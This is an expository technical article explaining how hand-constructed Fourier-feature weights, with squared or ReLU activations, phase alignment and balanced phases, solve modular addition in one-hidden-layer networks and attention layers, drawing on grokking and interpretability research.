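# Closed-form weights for modular arithmetic in small neural networks

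## The task, the network and the Fourier basis

Modular addition works like counting hours on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock because the count restarts after twelve. For a modulus p, x and y are integers from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when x + y is divided by p. Researchers often use this task to study how neural networks learn. All its questions and answers fit in one small table, but a network that has seen only part of the table must learn some of its structure to get the rest right.

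Surprisingly, a person can write down a working network for this task by hand. One hidden layer is enough, and the weights of each hidden neuron are the values of a cosine wave at the integers 0 to p − 1. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for such weights and reports that gradient descent, starting from random weights, arrives at nearly the same ones. Nobody has a formula for the weights of most trained networks.

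### The addition table and the network

For p = 5 the whole task is this table, with x down the side and y along the top:

| x + y mod 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every answer occurs exactly once in each row and once in each column. In general there are p² pairs, which gives 25 here, 529 for p = 23 and 12,769 for p = 113. The last two moduli recur in the experiments. Throughout, p is an odd prime unless stated otherwise.

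Each input enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of p numbers with a 1 in the position that marks the integer and zeros elsewhere. For p = 5, the input 3 is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so the encoding does not place 3 between 2 and 4, and any circular order in the trained weights comes from the table.

The hidden layer has M neurons. Neuron i has three weight vectors of length p: uᵢ for the first input, vᵢ for the second and wᵢ for the output. Multiplying a one-hot vector by uᵢ simply picks out the entry uᵢ[x], so the neuron receives the number uᵢ[x] + vᵢ[y]. It applies an activation function σ to that number and adds the result, times wᵢ, to the output:

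f(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ · σ(uᵢ[x] + vᵢ[y])

The output f(x, y) is a list of p scores, one for each candidate answer j, and the network's answer is the candidate with the highest score. The usual choices for σ are the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the square, σ(z) = z². The network has no bias terms. Some researchers share the input weights, so that u and v are the same vector, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*.

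Adding the same constant to all p scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the answer. An ideal output would be the indicator function, which is 1 for the correct candidate and 0 for every other, but a network that outputs a positive multiple of this function plus a constant gives the same answers.

The network needs a nonlinear σ and more than one neuron. If σ left its input unchanged, the score of candidate j would be a number that depends on x and j plus a number that depends on y and j. Every answer occurs once in each row and column, so adding up the correct scores over the whole table would count each of those numbers exactly once. The total would be the same if every pair contributed the average of its p scores instead. But a network with no mistakes needs a correct score above that average for every pair, so a purely linear network must get at least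 one pair wrong. Memana (2026) remarks in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a single ReLU neuron cannot get the whole table right either. Its activation is never negative and multiplies one fixed vector w, so whenever the neuron is active, the candidate with the largest entry in w scores highest, whatever x and y are.

Training adjusts the 3pM weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the right answers. He and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, which first converts the scores into probabilities; Gromov mostly uses the squared distance to the correct one-hot vector. The architecture does not force the weights to be cosines. With p = 23 and 512 neurons, there are 35,328 weights for a table of 529 entries, which leaves plenty of room for very different solutions. Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023)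 note in *Where Do Features Come From?* that even with the square as activation, this kind of network can express a solution that merely memorises.

### Waves on the integers modulo p

Take a cosine wave and read off its values at the integers:

cos(2πkj/p + φ), for j = 0, 1, …, p − 1

The frequency k is the number of full waves that fit into the p integers, and the phase φ shifts the wave sideways. Adding p to j adds exactly k full turns to the angle, so the cosine does not change. When p = 5, for example, the wave has the same value at 2 and 7, as any function on the integers modulo 5 must.

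Frequencies k and p − k produce the same cosine values at the integers, so there are (p − 1)/2 distinct non-zero frequencies: 2 for p = 5, 11 for p = 23 and 56 for p = 113. When p is prime, multiplying the integers 0 to p − 1 by a non-zero k modulo p only reorders them, so a wave of frequency k takes the same p values as a wave of frequency 1, in a different order.

Any list of p numbers is a sum of such waves and a constant:

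u[j] = a₀ + Σₖ aₖ cos(2πkj/p + φₖ), with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2

One constant plus an amplitude aₖ and a phase φₖ for each frequency makes p numbers, as many as the list has entries. The discrete Fourier transform finds them. For a given k, A is 2/p times the sum over j of entry j multiplied by cos(2πkj/p), and B is the same quantity with sin(2πkj/p) in place of the cosine. Then aₖ = √(A² + B²), and φₖ is the angle for which aₖ cos φₖ = A and aₖ sin φₖ = −B.

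The recipe works because the constant, cosine and sine lists are perpendicular to one another as vectors with p entries. The transform is a change of basis, which describes the same list along different perpendicular axes. It loses no information, so the formula above can turn the amplitudes and phases back into the original numbers.

A Fourier feature is a weight vector that is a cosine of one frequency, so all its amplitude is at that frequency. A one-hot vector is the opposite extreme, spread as evenly as possible across the frequencies. Memana calculates that, once the average is subtracted, each frequency holds the same share, 2/(p − 1), of the one-hot vector's sum of squares. For p = 5 that is half each. The smallest prime for which "single-frequency" is a meaningful description is 5, because for p = 3 there is only one frequency and every vector is a constant plus a single wave. Random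 starting weights usually contain some of every frequency.

He and colleagues applied the transform to a trained network of 512 ReLU neurons with p = 23. Each neuron had one dominant frequency, the same in its input and output weights, and a fitted cosine matched the weights almost exactly.

### The cosine-sum identity

The exact solutions all rest on one fact about these waves. Fix an integer s and add up the cosines of all the frequencies at s:

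C(s) = Σₖ cos(2πks/p), with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2

The sum is (p − 1)/2 if s is a multiple of p, and −1/2 for every other s.

In the first case, s is a multiple of p, so every angle is a whole number of turns and each of the (p − 1)/2 cosines is 1.

For any other s, let z = e^(2πis/p). Then z ≠ 1, but z^p = 1. Let S = 1 + z + z² + … + z^(p−1). Multiplying S by z turns each term into the next one and the last term into 1, so zS = S. Since z ≠ 1, S must be 0. The real part of z^k is cos(2πks/p), so the cosines for k = 0 to p − 1 also add up to 0. The term for k = 0 is 1, and the remaining terms form equal pairs, k with p − k, so 1 + 2C(s) = 0 and C(s) = −1/2. The argument holds for any odd p, prime or not.

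For p = 5 there are two frequencies to add:

| s | cos(2πs/5) | cos(4πs/5) | C(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |

With s = x + y − j, the sum of the cosines cos(2πk(x + y − j)/p) is large for the correct candidate j and equally low for all the wrong ones. For example, if x = 3, y = 4 and p = 5, the scores for j = 0 to 4 are −0.5, −0.5, 2, −0.5 and −0.5, so the highest score is at the correct answer, j = 2. The sum equals the indicator function for the correct answer multiplied by p/2, minus 1/2, so a network that produces these scores solves the task on every input.

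One frequency is enough to get the answers right. As Edelman and colleagues point out, cos(2πk(x + y − j)/p) is highest at the correct j for any non-zero k. But the margin, the gap between the correct score and the best wrong one, is small when p is large. With one frequency it is 1 − cos(2π/p), which is 0.69 for p = 5 but only about 0.0015 for p = 113. Using all 56 frequencies for p = 113 raises it to 56.5, a little more than 1 per frequency, because the waves all peak at the correct answer and cancel elsewhere. A subset of the frequencies gives a margin in between. The correct answer still scores highest, but the wrong answers no longer all score the same.

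A network can use the identity only if its activation function supplies products of terms in x and y. Each hidden neuron receives the sum of a number that depends on x and a number that depends on y, but the cosine of a sum of angles requires products of such terms: cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

### Grokking and the question behind the formulas

Interest in modular addition grew out of a puzzling training result. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) took tables like the one above for a dozen operations, trained a small transformer (the attention-based network behind today's language models) on a random part of each table, and tested it on the rest. For division modulo 97 with half the table as training data, accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and took close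 to a million to catch up. They used the term "grokking" for generalisation that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data. The result contradicted the usual expectation that a network that has overfitted so badly will not recover with more of the same training.

Several explanations appeared the following year. According to Gromov's short review, Ziming Liu, Ouail Kitouni and co-authors introduced a simpler architecture and a toy model in which grokking depends on how the embeddings move. The review also says that Vimal Thilak and co-authors argued that, without regularisation, grokking under the Adam optimiser needs sudden explosions in the training loss. In August 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum argued in a blog post that a person can work out the learned algorithm from the weights. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) then induced grokking on images, language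 and molecules and removed it from algorithmic tasks, which suggests that delayed generalisation and learning arithmetic can each occur without the other. Gromov's formula and a full paper from Nanda's group both appeared in January 2023.

That paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), examined a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, which generalised after around 10,000 passes through them. The transformer's weights turned each input into sines and cosines at five main frequencies k, combined these into rotations by the sum of the inputs, and scored each candidate answer j by a weighted sum of cos(2πk(x + y − j)/p), the same waves as in the identity above.

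The cosines do not depend on grokking. Edelman et al. and He et al. ran their main experiments on the complete table, which left no held-back entries on which to observe delayed generalization, and single-frequency neurons still appeared.

Three questions here are easy to confuse. The first is which weights would solve the task. An algebraic proof can settle this without any training run. The second is which weights training actually finds. This has to be measured, and the answer can vary with the activation function, the optimiser and the fraction of the table used for training. The third is why training finds those weights rather than, say, a memorising solution. Answering it requires a theory of gradient descent, which an exact formula for the weights does not provide.

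The last question is the least settled. Memana constructed starting weights, which random initialisation produces with positive probability, from which a single ReLU neuron becomes permanently inactive while its weights are still spread over several frequencies. A single neuron is much simpler than a full network, but the example rules out the simplest explanation, that every neuron must end up with one frequency. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026), Wang, Yao and colleagues still called it unclear how gradient training selects these solutions, and proposed a mechanism based on the statistics of the training data.

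## Weights that solve modular addition with a squared activation

With σ(z) = z², the hidden layer supplies the products that the cosine-sum identity needs, because (A + B)² = A² + 2AB + B². Gromov's formula gives each hidden neuron three cosines of the same frequency k:

u[x] = cos(2πkx/p + φ₁)

v[y] = cos(2πky/p + φ₂)

w[j] = cos(2πkj/p + φ₃)

The first neuron has frequency 1, the second has frequency 2, and so on. Frequencies above (p − 1)/2 repeat the same waves, so a wider network has more neurons per frequency but no new frequencies. The phases differ between neurons, but within each neuron they satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. Most of the construction depends on this condition, which is called phase alignment.

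### Nine waves from one neuron

It helps to abbreviate the three angles: α = 2πkx/p + φ₁, β = 2πky/p + φ₂ and γ = 2πkj/p + φ₃. The neuron receives cos α + cos β and squares it. Two school identities, cos² α = ½ + ½ cos 2α and 2 cos α cos β = cos(α + β) + cos(α − β), turn the square into a sum of plain cosines:

(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½ cos 2α + ½ cos 2β + cos(α + β) + cos(α − β)

The output weight then multiplies everything by cos γ. Each of the four cosines on the right splits in two, because cos A cos γ = ½ cos(A − γ) + ½ cos(A + γ), and the constant 1 becomes cos γ. One neuron thus adds nine waves to the score of candidate j. Each row of the table stands for one wave, amplitude × cos(2πks/p + phase):

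| s | Amplitude | Phase | Phase if φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y − j | 1/2 | φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ | 0 |
| x + y + j | 1/2 | φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ |
| x − y − j | 1/2 | φ₁ − φ₂ − φ₃ | −2φ₂ |
| x − y + j | 1/2 | φ₁ − φ₂ + φ₃ | 2φ₁ |
| 2x − j | 1/4 | 2φ₁ − φ₃ | φ₁ − φ₂ |
| 2x + j | 1/4 | 2φ₁ + φ₃ | 3φ₁ + φ₂ |
| 2y − j | 1/4 | 2φ₂ − φ₃ | φ₂ − φ₁ |
| 2y + j | 1/4 | 2φ₂ + φ₃ | φ₁ + 3φ₂ |
| j | 1 | φ₃ | φ₁ + φ₂ |

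As a check, the amplitudes add up to 4, the largest output a neuron can give, (1 + 1)² × 1. The expansion printed in Gromov's paper has a few errors in its phase labels. For example, its two waves in 2y carry the phase of the first input. These errors do not affect the argument.

### Constructive and destructive interference

Only the first wave in the table is useful. With aligned phases it is ½ cos(2πk(x + y − j)/p), which peaks at the right answer, j = x + y, whatever the neuron's frequency. The useful waves of all the neurons therefore reinforce one another there (constructive interference). If the N neurons are shared equally among the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, then by the cosine-sum identity the useful waves add up to N/2 for the right answer and to −N/(2(p − 1)) for every other candidate.

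The phase condition also determines which task the network performs. If φ₃ were φ₁ − φ₂ instead, the phase of the wave in x − y − j would cancel, the peaks would line up at j = x − y, and the network would use the same cosines to subtract.

Alignment alone is not enough, however. Setting every phase to zero satisfies it, since 0 + 0 = 0, but the network would then give candidate 0 the highest score for every pair. This is because every output wave w would peak at j = 0, and the activations that multiply these waves are squares, so they are never negative. In the table, all nine waves would be in step across the frequencies, and the largest of them depends only on j.

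The other eight waves have to cancel. After alignment, each still has some combination of φ₁ and φ₂ in its phase, as the last column of the table shows, but the useful wave has neither. Neurons with the same frequency but different φ₁ and φ₂ therefore all produce the same useful wave, while their unwanted waves are shifted relative to each other and can average to zero. There are two ways to choose φ₁ and φ₂ so that this happens.

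### Random phases cancel approximately

For each neuron, Gromov draws φ₁ and φ₂ independently and uniformly from the circle and sets φ₃ to their sum. Each unwanted wave is then as likely to raise a score as to lower it.

The squared amplitudes of the eight unwanted cosines add up to 2, and a cosine at a random angle has an average square of ½, so each neuron adds noise with a variance of about 1 to each score. For N independent neurons, the variances add up to about N, so the typical noise is about √N. The signal is N/2, so quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the ratio of signal to noise.

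The formula with random phases is exact only in the limit of infinite width. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) scale the weights so that the score of the right answer tends to 1, and estimate that the error on that scale is of order 1/√N. The leftover terms at finite width are visible in the Fourier transform of the score that Gromov computed for candidate 6 over every pair with p = 97. It has a strong peak for pairs with x + y = 6 and weak ones for 2x = 6, 2y = 6 and x − y = 6.

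How wide the network has to be in practice is an empirical matter. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, built such networks for p = 97 without any training, with 40 random draws of the phases at each width, and counted the right answers. The table sets his accuracies beside the estimates of signal and noise from the argument above:

| Neurons | Signal N/2 | Noise √N | Ratio | Accuracy |
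|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 19.54% |
| 32 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 61.53% |
| 64 | 32 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 95.62% |
| 96 | 48 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 99.65% |
| 128 | 64 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 99.97% |
| 192 | 96 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 100.00% |

When the signal is twice the noise, the network gives the right answer only about one time in five, because the correct candidate must score higher than all 96 others, each with its own noise. At 16 and 32 neurons, the network also lacks some of the frequencies. Trained networks can work with fewer neurons than networks with random phases need, because an optimiser can tune the individual phases.

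### Balanced phases cancel exactly

The phases can be chosen instead of drawn at random. If each unwanted combination of phases is spread evenly around the circle across the neurons of one frequency, the unwanted waves add up to exactly zero for every x, y and j. The eight unwanted waves involve seven combinations, because φ₁ − φ₂ and φ₂ − φ₁ differ only in sign.

Six neurons per frequency are enough. Number them t = 0 to 5 and set

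φ₁ = πt/3, φ₂ = 4πt/3, φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ = 5πt/3

Every combination is now a multiple of πt/3, and full turns do not matter, so only the remainder of the multiplier after division by 6 counts:

| Combination | Multiplier of πt/3 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ | 10 | 4 |
| 2φ₁ | 2 | 2 |
| 2φ₂ | 8 | 2 |
| φ₁ − φ₂ | −3 | 3 |
| 3φ₁ + φ₂ | 7 | 1 |
| φ₁ + 3φ₂ | 13 | 1 |
| φ₁ + φ₂ | 5 | 5 |

No multiplier m is divisible by 6, so z = e^(iπm/3) satisfies z⁶ = 1 but z ≠ 1. The argument behind the cosine-sum identity then shows that 1 + z + z² + z³ + z⁴ + z⁵ = 0, so all seven sums vanish. Only the six copies of the useful wave remain, each with amplitude ½, so the six neurons together contribute exactly 3 cos(2πk(x + y − j)/p).

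With p = 5 there are two frequencies and hence 12 neurons. Take x = 3 and y = 4, so that the right answer is 2. The six neurons of frequency 1 behave as follows, with phases in degrees and the other figures rounded:

| t | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ | Activation | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 60 | 240 | 300 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.08 | −0.70 | −0.51 |
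| 2 | 120 | 120 | 240 | 2.50 | −1.25 | 1.68 | 2.29 | −0.26 | −2.45 |
| 3 | 180 | 0 | 180 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −0.39 | 1.01 | 1.01 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 240 | 240 | 120 | 1.17 | −0.59 | −1.15 | −0.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 300 | 120 | 60 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Sum | | | | 6.00 | −2.43 | 0.93 | 3.00 | 0.93 | −2.43 |

The six neurons of frequency 2 contribute 0.93, −2.43, 3.00, −2.43 and 0.93 in the same order. The totals are −1.5, −1.5, 6, −1.5 and −1.5. Every other pair also gives 6 for the right answer and −1.5 for the rest. For a general odd p, these scores are 3(p − 1)/2 and −3/2, so the output is the indicator function multiplied by 3p/2, minus 3/2.

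He and colleagues describe this kind of cancellation as majority voting, although in the example most neurons don't give the correct candidate, 2, their highest score. Only the neuron t = 2 does so outright, and t = 3 scores candidates 2 and 3 equally. The right answer comes from the weighted sum of the neurons' scores. As with a single ReLU neuron, the inputs change only how much each neuron counts in that sum, not which candidate it scores highest.

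The phases in the example look arbitrary but have a simple structure. Neurons t and t + 3 have the same v, while u and w have opposite signs. Together such a pair computes

(cos α + cos β)² cos γ − (cos β − cos α)² cos γ = 4 cos α cos β cos γ

The pair turns squares into a product, which removes the waves in 2x, in 2y and in j alone. The product contains the useful wave and three unwanted ones. The three pairs have equal input phases of 0°, 120° and 240° (up to the choice of which neuron in the pair comes first), and this spacing cancels the three unwanted waves.

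The pairing also shows why separate weights for the two inputs are convenient. If every neuron had φ₁ = φ₂, then φ₁ − φ₂ would always be zero, so no choice of phases could cancel the waves in 2x − j and 2y − j, and spurious peaks would appear at 2x and 2y.

### How many neurons and frequencies are needed

A network needs far fewer resources to give the right candidate the highest score than to give all the wrong ones the same score.

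One frequency is enough for the first purpose. The six neurons above, all with k = 1, produce the scores 3 cos(2π(x + y − j)/p) and get the whole table right for p = 5, p = 97 or any larger prime. Six neurons can therefore do what 64 neurons with random phases do only 95.62% of the time, but the margin of a single wave is small. For p = 97 it is 1 − cos(2π/97), or about 0.0021. In the six-neuron network, the right answer scores 3 and the next candidates about 2.9937. Larger weights widen the gap quickly, since the output grows with the cube of the weights. Even so, all the weights would have to be about five times as large before a softmax, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, gave the right answer a probability of one half.

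Two frequencies separate the right answer from the wrong ones much better than one, because each frequency has different near misses. With k = 1 they are the immediate neighbours of the right answer. With k = 10 and p = 97 they are the candidates 29 places away, because 10 × 29 = 290 is one less than 3 × 97. A candidate that nearly matches on one wave scores poorly on the other, so the sum of the two waves has a gap of about 0.205, nearly a hundred times the gap of either wave alone.

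With all 48 frequencies and six neurons for each, the right answer scores 144 and every other candidate scores −1.5, a gap of 145.5. That is about 0.5 per neuron, compared with 0.001 for the network with one frequency. He et al. found the same tendency when they compared designs with equal numbers of neurons. In their networks, which share the input weights, the gap was largest when the neurons covered all the frequencies with evenly balanced phases.

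Spreading the neurons over many frequencies also makes the answer less sensitive to noise. Suppose all the neurons have frequency 1 and random phases. Every leftover wave is then a cosine of frequency 1 in j, so the total is too, but its peak is shifted away from the right answer. The network answers correctly only if the shift is less than half a step, which is π/97 or 0.032 radians for p = 97. A typical shift is about 2/√N radians for N neurons. By this estimate, a network of 3,600 such neurons would still get about a third of the pairs wrong, while Swaroop got them all right with only 192 neurons of varied frequencies. One frequency is enough in the limit of infinite width, and Wang and colleagues prove for ReLU neurons that any choice of non-zero frequencies works with probability tending to 1 as the width grows.

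A clean indicator function requires all (p − 1)/2 non-zero frequencies, because it contains them all in equal amounts and a neuron whose output weights are a single wave can supply only that wave's frequency. Gromov's count is one higher because it includes k = 0, but a neuron of frequency zero has constant output weights and so raises all the scores equally.

Tian (2024) proves in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* that six neurons per frequency are enough, or 3(p − 1) in total. The phases in the example are one case of his construction. An earlier design by Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, uses eight neurons per frequency and is a special case of Gromov's scheme.

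Tian also gets by with fewer. Four neurons of one frequency can cancel every unwanted wave except the one that depends on j alone. One such set, in degrees, has (φ₁, φ₂) = (0, 0), (90, −90), (0, −90) and (90, −180). Its contribution to the score of candidate j is

2 cos(2πk(x + y − j)/p) + 2 cos(2πkj/p) + 2 sin(2πkj/p)

The last two terms are the same for every pair of inputs, so a fixed correction to the scores can remove them. The network has no bias terms, but a group of six balanced neurons can supply this correction. Their activations always add up to 6, as in the table above, so adding the same vector to all six output weights shifts the scores by a fixed amount. One frequency therefore keeps its six neurons to supply the correction for all the others, which need only four each. The total is 6 + 4 × ((p − 1)/2 − 1) = 2p neurons.

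There is also a floor that holds for any weights, cosines or not. The network's output is always a weighted sum of the vectors w. The p ideal outputs, once their averages are subtracted, point in p − 1 independent directions, and fewer than p − 1 vectors cannot span them. For p = 97 the counts compare as follows:

| Aim | Design | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score is right | One frequency, balanced phases | 6 |
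| Highest score is right | Varied frequencies, random phases | about 192 |
| Clean indicator | Four per frequency, six for one of them | 194 |
| Clean indicator | Six per frequency | 288 |
| Clean indicator | Minimum for any weights | 96 |

The constructions leave open whether any network between 96 and 194 neurons can produce the clean indicator.

Most of this carries over to moduli that are not prime. The balanced design with all frequencies works for any odd p. A network with a single frequency needs a k that shares no factor with p. With p = 9 and k = 3, for example, the wave repeats every three integers, so three candidates tie. An even p has one extra frequency, k = p/2, whose wave alternates between 1 and −1. Tian adds only two neurons for it.

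### The complex-valued version

The algebra becomes much shorter if the weights are complex numbers. In an appendix Gromov replaces each cosine with a complex exponential:

u[x] = e^(i(2πkx/p + φ₁))

v[y] = e^(i(2πky/p + φ₂))

w[j] = e^(−i(2πkj/p + φ₃))

The activation is still the plain square, z², and not the squared length of the complex number. With α, β and γ as before, one neuron outputs

(e^(iα) + e^(iβ))² e^(−iγ) = e^(i(2α − γ)) + e^(i(2β − γ)) + 2e^(i(α + β − γ))

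Complex weights produce three waves instead of nine. A real cosine is the average of two exponentials that rotate in opposite directions, cos α = ½(e^(iα) + e^(−iα)). Multiplying real cosines therefore produces every combination of the two directions, including unwanted waves in x − y and x + y + j. A complex weight rotates in only one direction, so the exponents add and most of these combinations never arise.

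The last of the three waves is the useful one, and φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ again removes its phase. The other two have phases φ₁ − φ₂ and φ₂ − φ₁. Random phases make them small, as in the real case, but two neurons per frequency are enough to cancel them exactly. Both neurons have φ₂ = 0, one has φ₁ = 0 and the other φ₁ = π, and each has φ₃ = φ₁. The unwanted waves of the two neurons then have opposite signs, and the pair outputs 4e^(2πik(x + y − j)/p).

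Frequencies k and p − k now give different waves because they rotate in opposite directions, so k runs from 1 to p − 1. Summing the exponentials over all k gives 4(p − 1) for the right answer and −4 for every other candidate. The imaginary parts of the terms for k and p − k cancel, so the scores are real even though the weights need not be.

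## Shared input weights and attention

Many networks use the same weights for both inputs. A transformer represents an integer by the same vector, its embedding, in either position. If the attention layer averages the two embeddings, the hidden layer receives only their sum, up to scale. Every neuron then has u = v and a single input phase φ. This suits the task because x + y = y + x, but each neuron responds weakly to some pairs, and the scores have two extra peaks.

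### A factor that depends on the difference

Write ω for 2πk/p. With shared weights, a neuron of frequency k receives

cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) = 2 cos(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ)

The second factor contains the sum x + y, which the network needs. The first factor depends only on the difference x − y and does not contain φ, so it is the same for every neuron of that frequency. Where it is close to zero, all of these neurons have activations close to zero.

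The embedding places each integer x on a circle at the angle ωx, and the average of two embeddings is the midpoint between their points. If the points are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. For odd p, no two points are exactly opposite, and the midpoint's smallest distance from the centre is sin(π/(2p)), which is 0.31 for p = 5 and 0.027 for p = 59.

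Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, prove that the factor appears in every symmetric function that is linear in the sines and cosines of the two angles, so no choice of weights can avoid it. They also found it in a trained one-layer transformer with constant attention and p = 59. When they kept only one circle of its embedding, accuracy fell to zero for certain values of x − y and to 32.8% overall. A formula with the factor explained about 99% of the variance in the resulting scores, and the same formula without it explained about 75%. They call this algorithm the Pizza because the midpoints of each sum fall into a pair of slices. They contrast it with the Clock, which adds the angles by multiplying sines and cosines of the two inputs and so doesn't have the factor.

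### Spurious peaks at 2x and 2y

With a squared activation, each neuron contributes nine waves to the scores. Sharing the input weights makes the two input phases equal, φ₁ = φ₂ = φ. If the output phase is ψ, the waves in x + y − j, 2x − j and 2y − j then all have phase 2φ − ψ, so any choice of phases that cancelled the waves in 2x − j and 2y − j would also cancel the useful wave in x + y − j. Phase alignment, ψ = 2φ, makes all three peak at full strength.

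The other six waves have phases of ±2φ or 4φ after alignment. They cancel if the sums of e^(2iφ) and e^(4iφ) over the neurons of each frequency are both zero. Three neurons with phases 0, π/3 and 2π/3 meet both conditions. Two neurons cannot, because if their values of e^(2iφ) are opposite, their values of e^(4iφ) are equal and so don't sum to zero.

With n such neurons, one frequency contributes

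(n/2) cos(ω(x + y − j)) + (n/4) cos(ω(2x − j)) + (n/4) cos(ω(2y − j))

which is the same as n cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y − j)). The cosine-sum identity then gives the total over all frequencies:

score of j = (n/2) · (−1 + (p/2)[j = x + y] + (p/4)[j = 2x] + (p/4)[j = 2y])

Each square bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 if not. This is Proposition 4.2 of He and colleagues, who call the output a flawed indicator function. Measured from the background, the spurious peaks at 2x and 2y are half as high as the peak at the right answer. If x = y, all three peaks coincide and the output is a clean indicator.

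Their Definition 4.1 has two misprints. It requires exp(iι Σφ) = 0 for ι = 2 and 4, which is impossible because an exponential is never zero. The correct condition is Σ exp(iιφ) = 0, with the sum outside the exponential. The definition also gives the neurons' common scale as αβ², where α is the amplitude of the input weights and β that of the output weights. The scale should be α²β because the activation squares the input weights, and the formula above needs this factor when the amplitudes are not 1. A web post about the paper has the correct phase condition but the same incorrect scale.

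For p = 5, three neurons on each of the two frequencies make six in all. With x = 3 and y = 4, the right answer is 2 and the spurious peaks are at 1 and 3:

| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −1.59 | 0.61 | 1.96 | 0.61 | −1.59 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.29 | −0.23 | 0.09 |
| Total | −1.5 | 0.375 | 2.25 | 0.375 | −1.5 |

Frequency 2 hardly contributes, because 3 and 4 lie almost opposite each other on its circle. For pairs that differ by 2, frequency 2 contributes most of the total and the other frequency hardly contributes. The total for the right answer is 2.25 when x ≠ y and 6 when x = y.

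### What sharing costs

When all frequencies are present, the right answer leads by np/8, which is half the np/4 lead that separate input weights give with the same number of neurons.

Sharing input weights shrinks the right answer's lead much more when there is only one frequency, because no other frequency compensates for the weak pairs. Three neurons still get the whole table right for p = 97, since the factor is never exactly zero. But for the worst pairs the lead is only 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.0063 for the six-neuron design with separate weights.

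In the comparison by He and colleagues, with 128 neurons and p = 23, the average cross-entropy loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and 7.41 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. The formula predicts a loss close to the last figure, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, because about 11.6 neurons per frequency give the correct answer a lead of 33.5 over two spurious peaks.

Half the circle is enough for the phases, although they concluded from experiments on part of the circle that the full circle is essential. Adding π to φ only reverses the sign of the input weights, which the square removes, and leaves the output phase 2φ unchanged. This also explains why, in their results, phases spread over an interval of 1.2π gave a lower loss (1.19 × 10⁻⁹) than phases spread over 1.6π (3.54 × 10⁻⁷). The shorter interval is close to π, where the cancellation is perfect, while the longer one is far from both π and 2π.

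Additional terms can remove the spurious peaks. Zhong and colleagues noticed that the circles in their constant-attention model came in pairs. The second circle of each pair has twice the frequency in the embedding but the original frequency in the output, and it contributes

−½ cos(ω(2x − j)) − ½ cos(ω(2y − j))

These are the spurious waves with the opposite sign. Each depends on only one of the inputs, so a skip connection, which carries the embeddings past the hidden layer, can produce them without a nonlinearity. Without a skip connection, pairs of squared neurons can produce them, because (s + 1)² − (s − 1)² = 4s. Four extra neurons per frequency, two for the cosine part and two for the sine part, turn the flawed output into a clean indicator, although these neurons no longer have a single frequency. The trained model made little use of its second circles, and its accuracy was still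 99.7% without them.

### Attention weights that multiply

Attention can multiply numbers from different tokens (here, the input integers) as well as average them, and the cosine of a sum requires such products. The multiplication happens in the attention score, which is the dot product of one token's query vector and another token's key vector. The score determines how much of the second token's value vector the layer passes on.

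Let y supply the query and x the key:

query = (cos ωy, −sin ωy)

key = (cos ωx, sin ωx)

score = cos ωx cos ωy − sin ωx sin ωy = cos(ω(x + y))

A second attention head works in parallel with its own weights. It uses the same key as the first head, and its query is (sin ωy, cos ωy), so its score is sin(ω(x + y)).

Suppose first that each head simply multiplies the value vector by the score. The value vectors do not depend on x: the first head's has the entries cos(ωj) for j = 0 to p − 1, and the second head's has the entries sin(ωj). Together the two heads output

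cos(ω(x + y)) cos(ωj) + sin(ω(x + y)) sin(ωj) = cos(ω(x + y − j))

This is the useful wave without the factor in x − y or spurious peaks, and it needs no hidden layer. With two heads per frequency, p − 1 heads produce the clean indicator up to scale and a constant.

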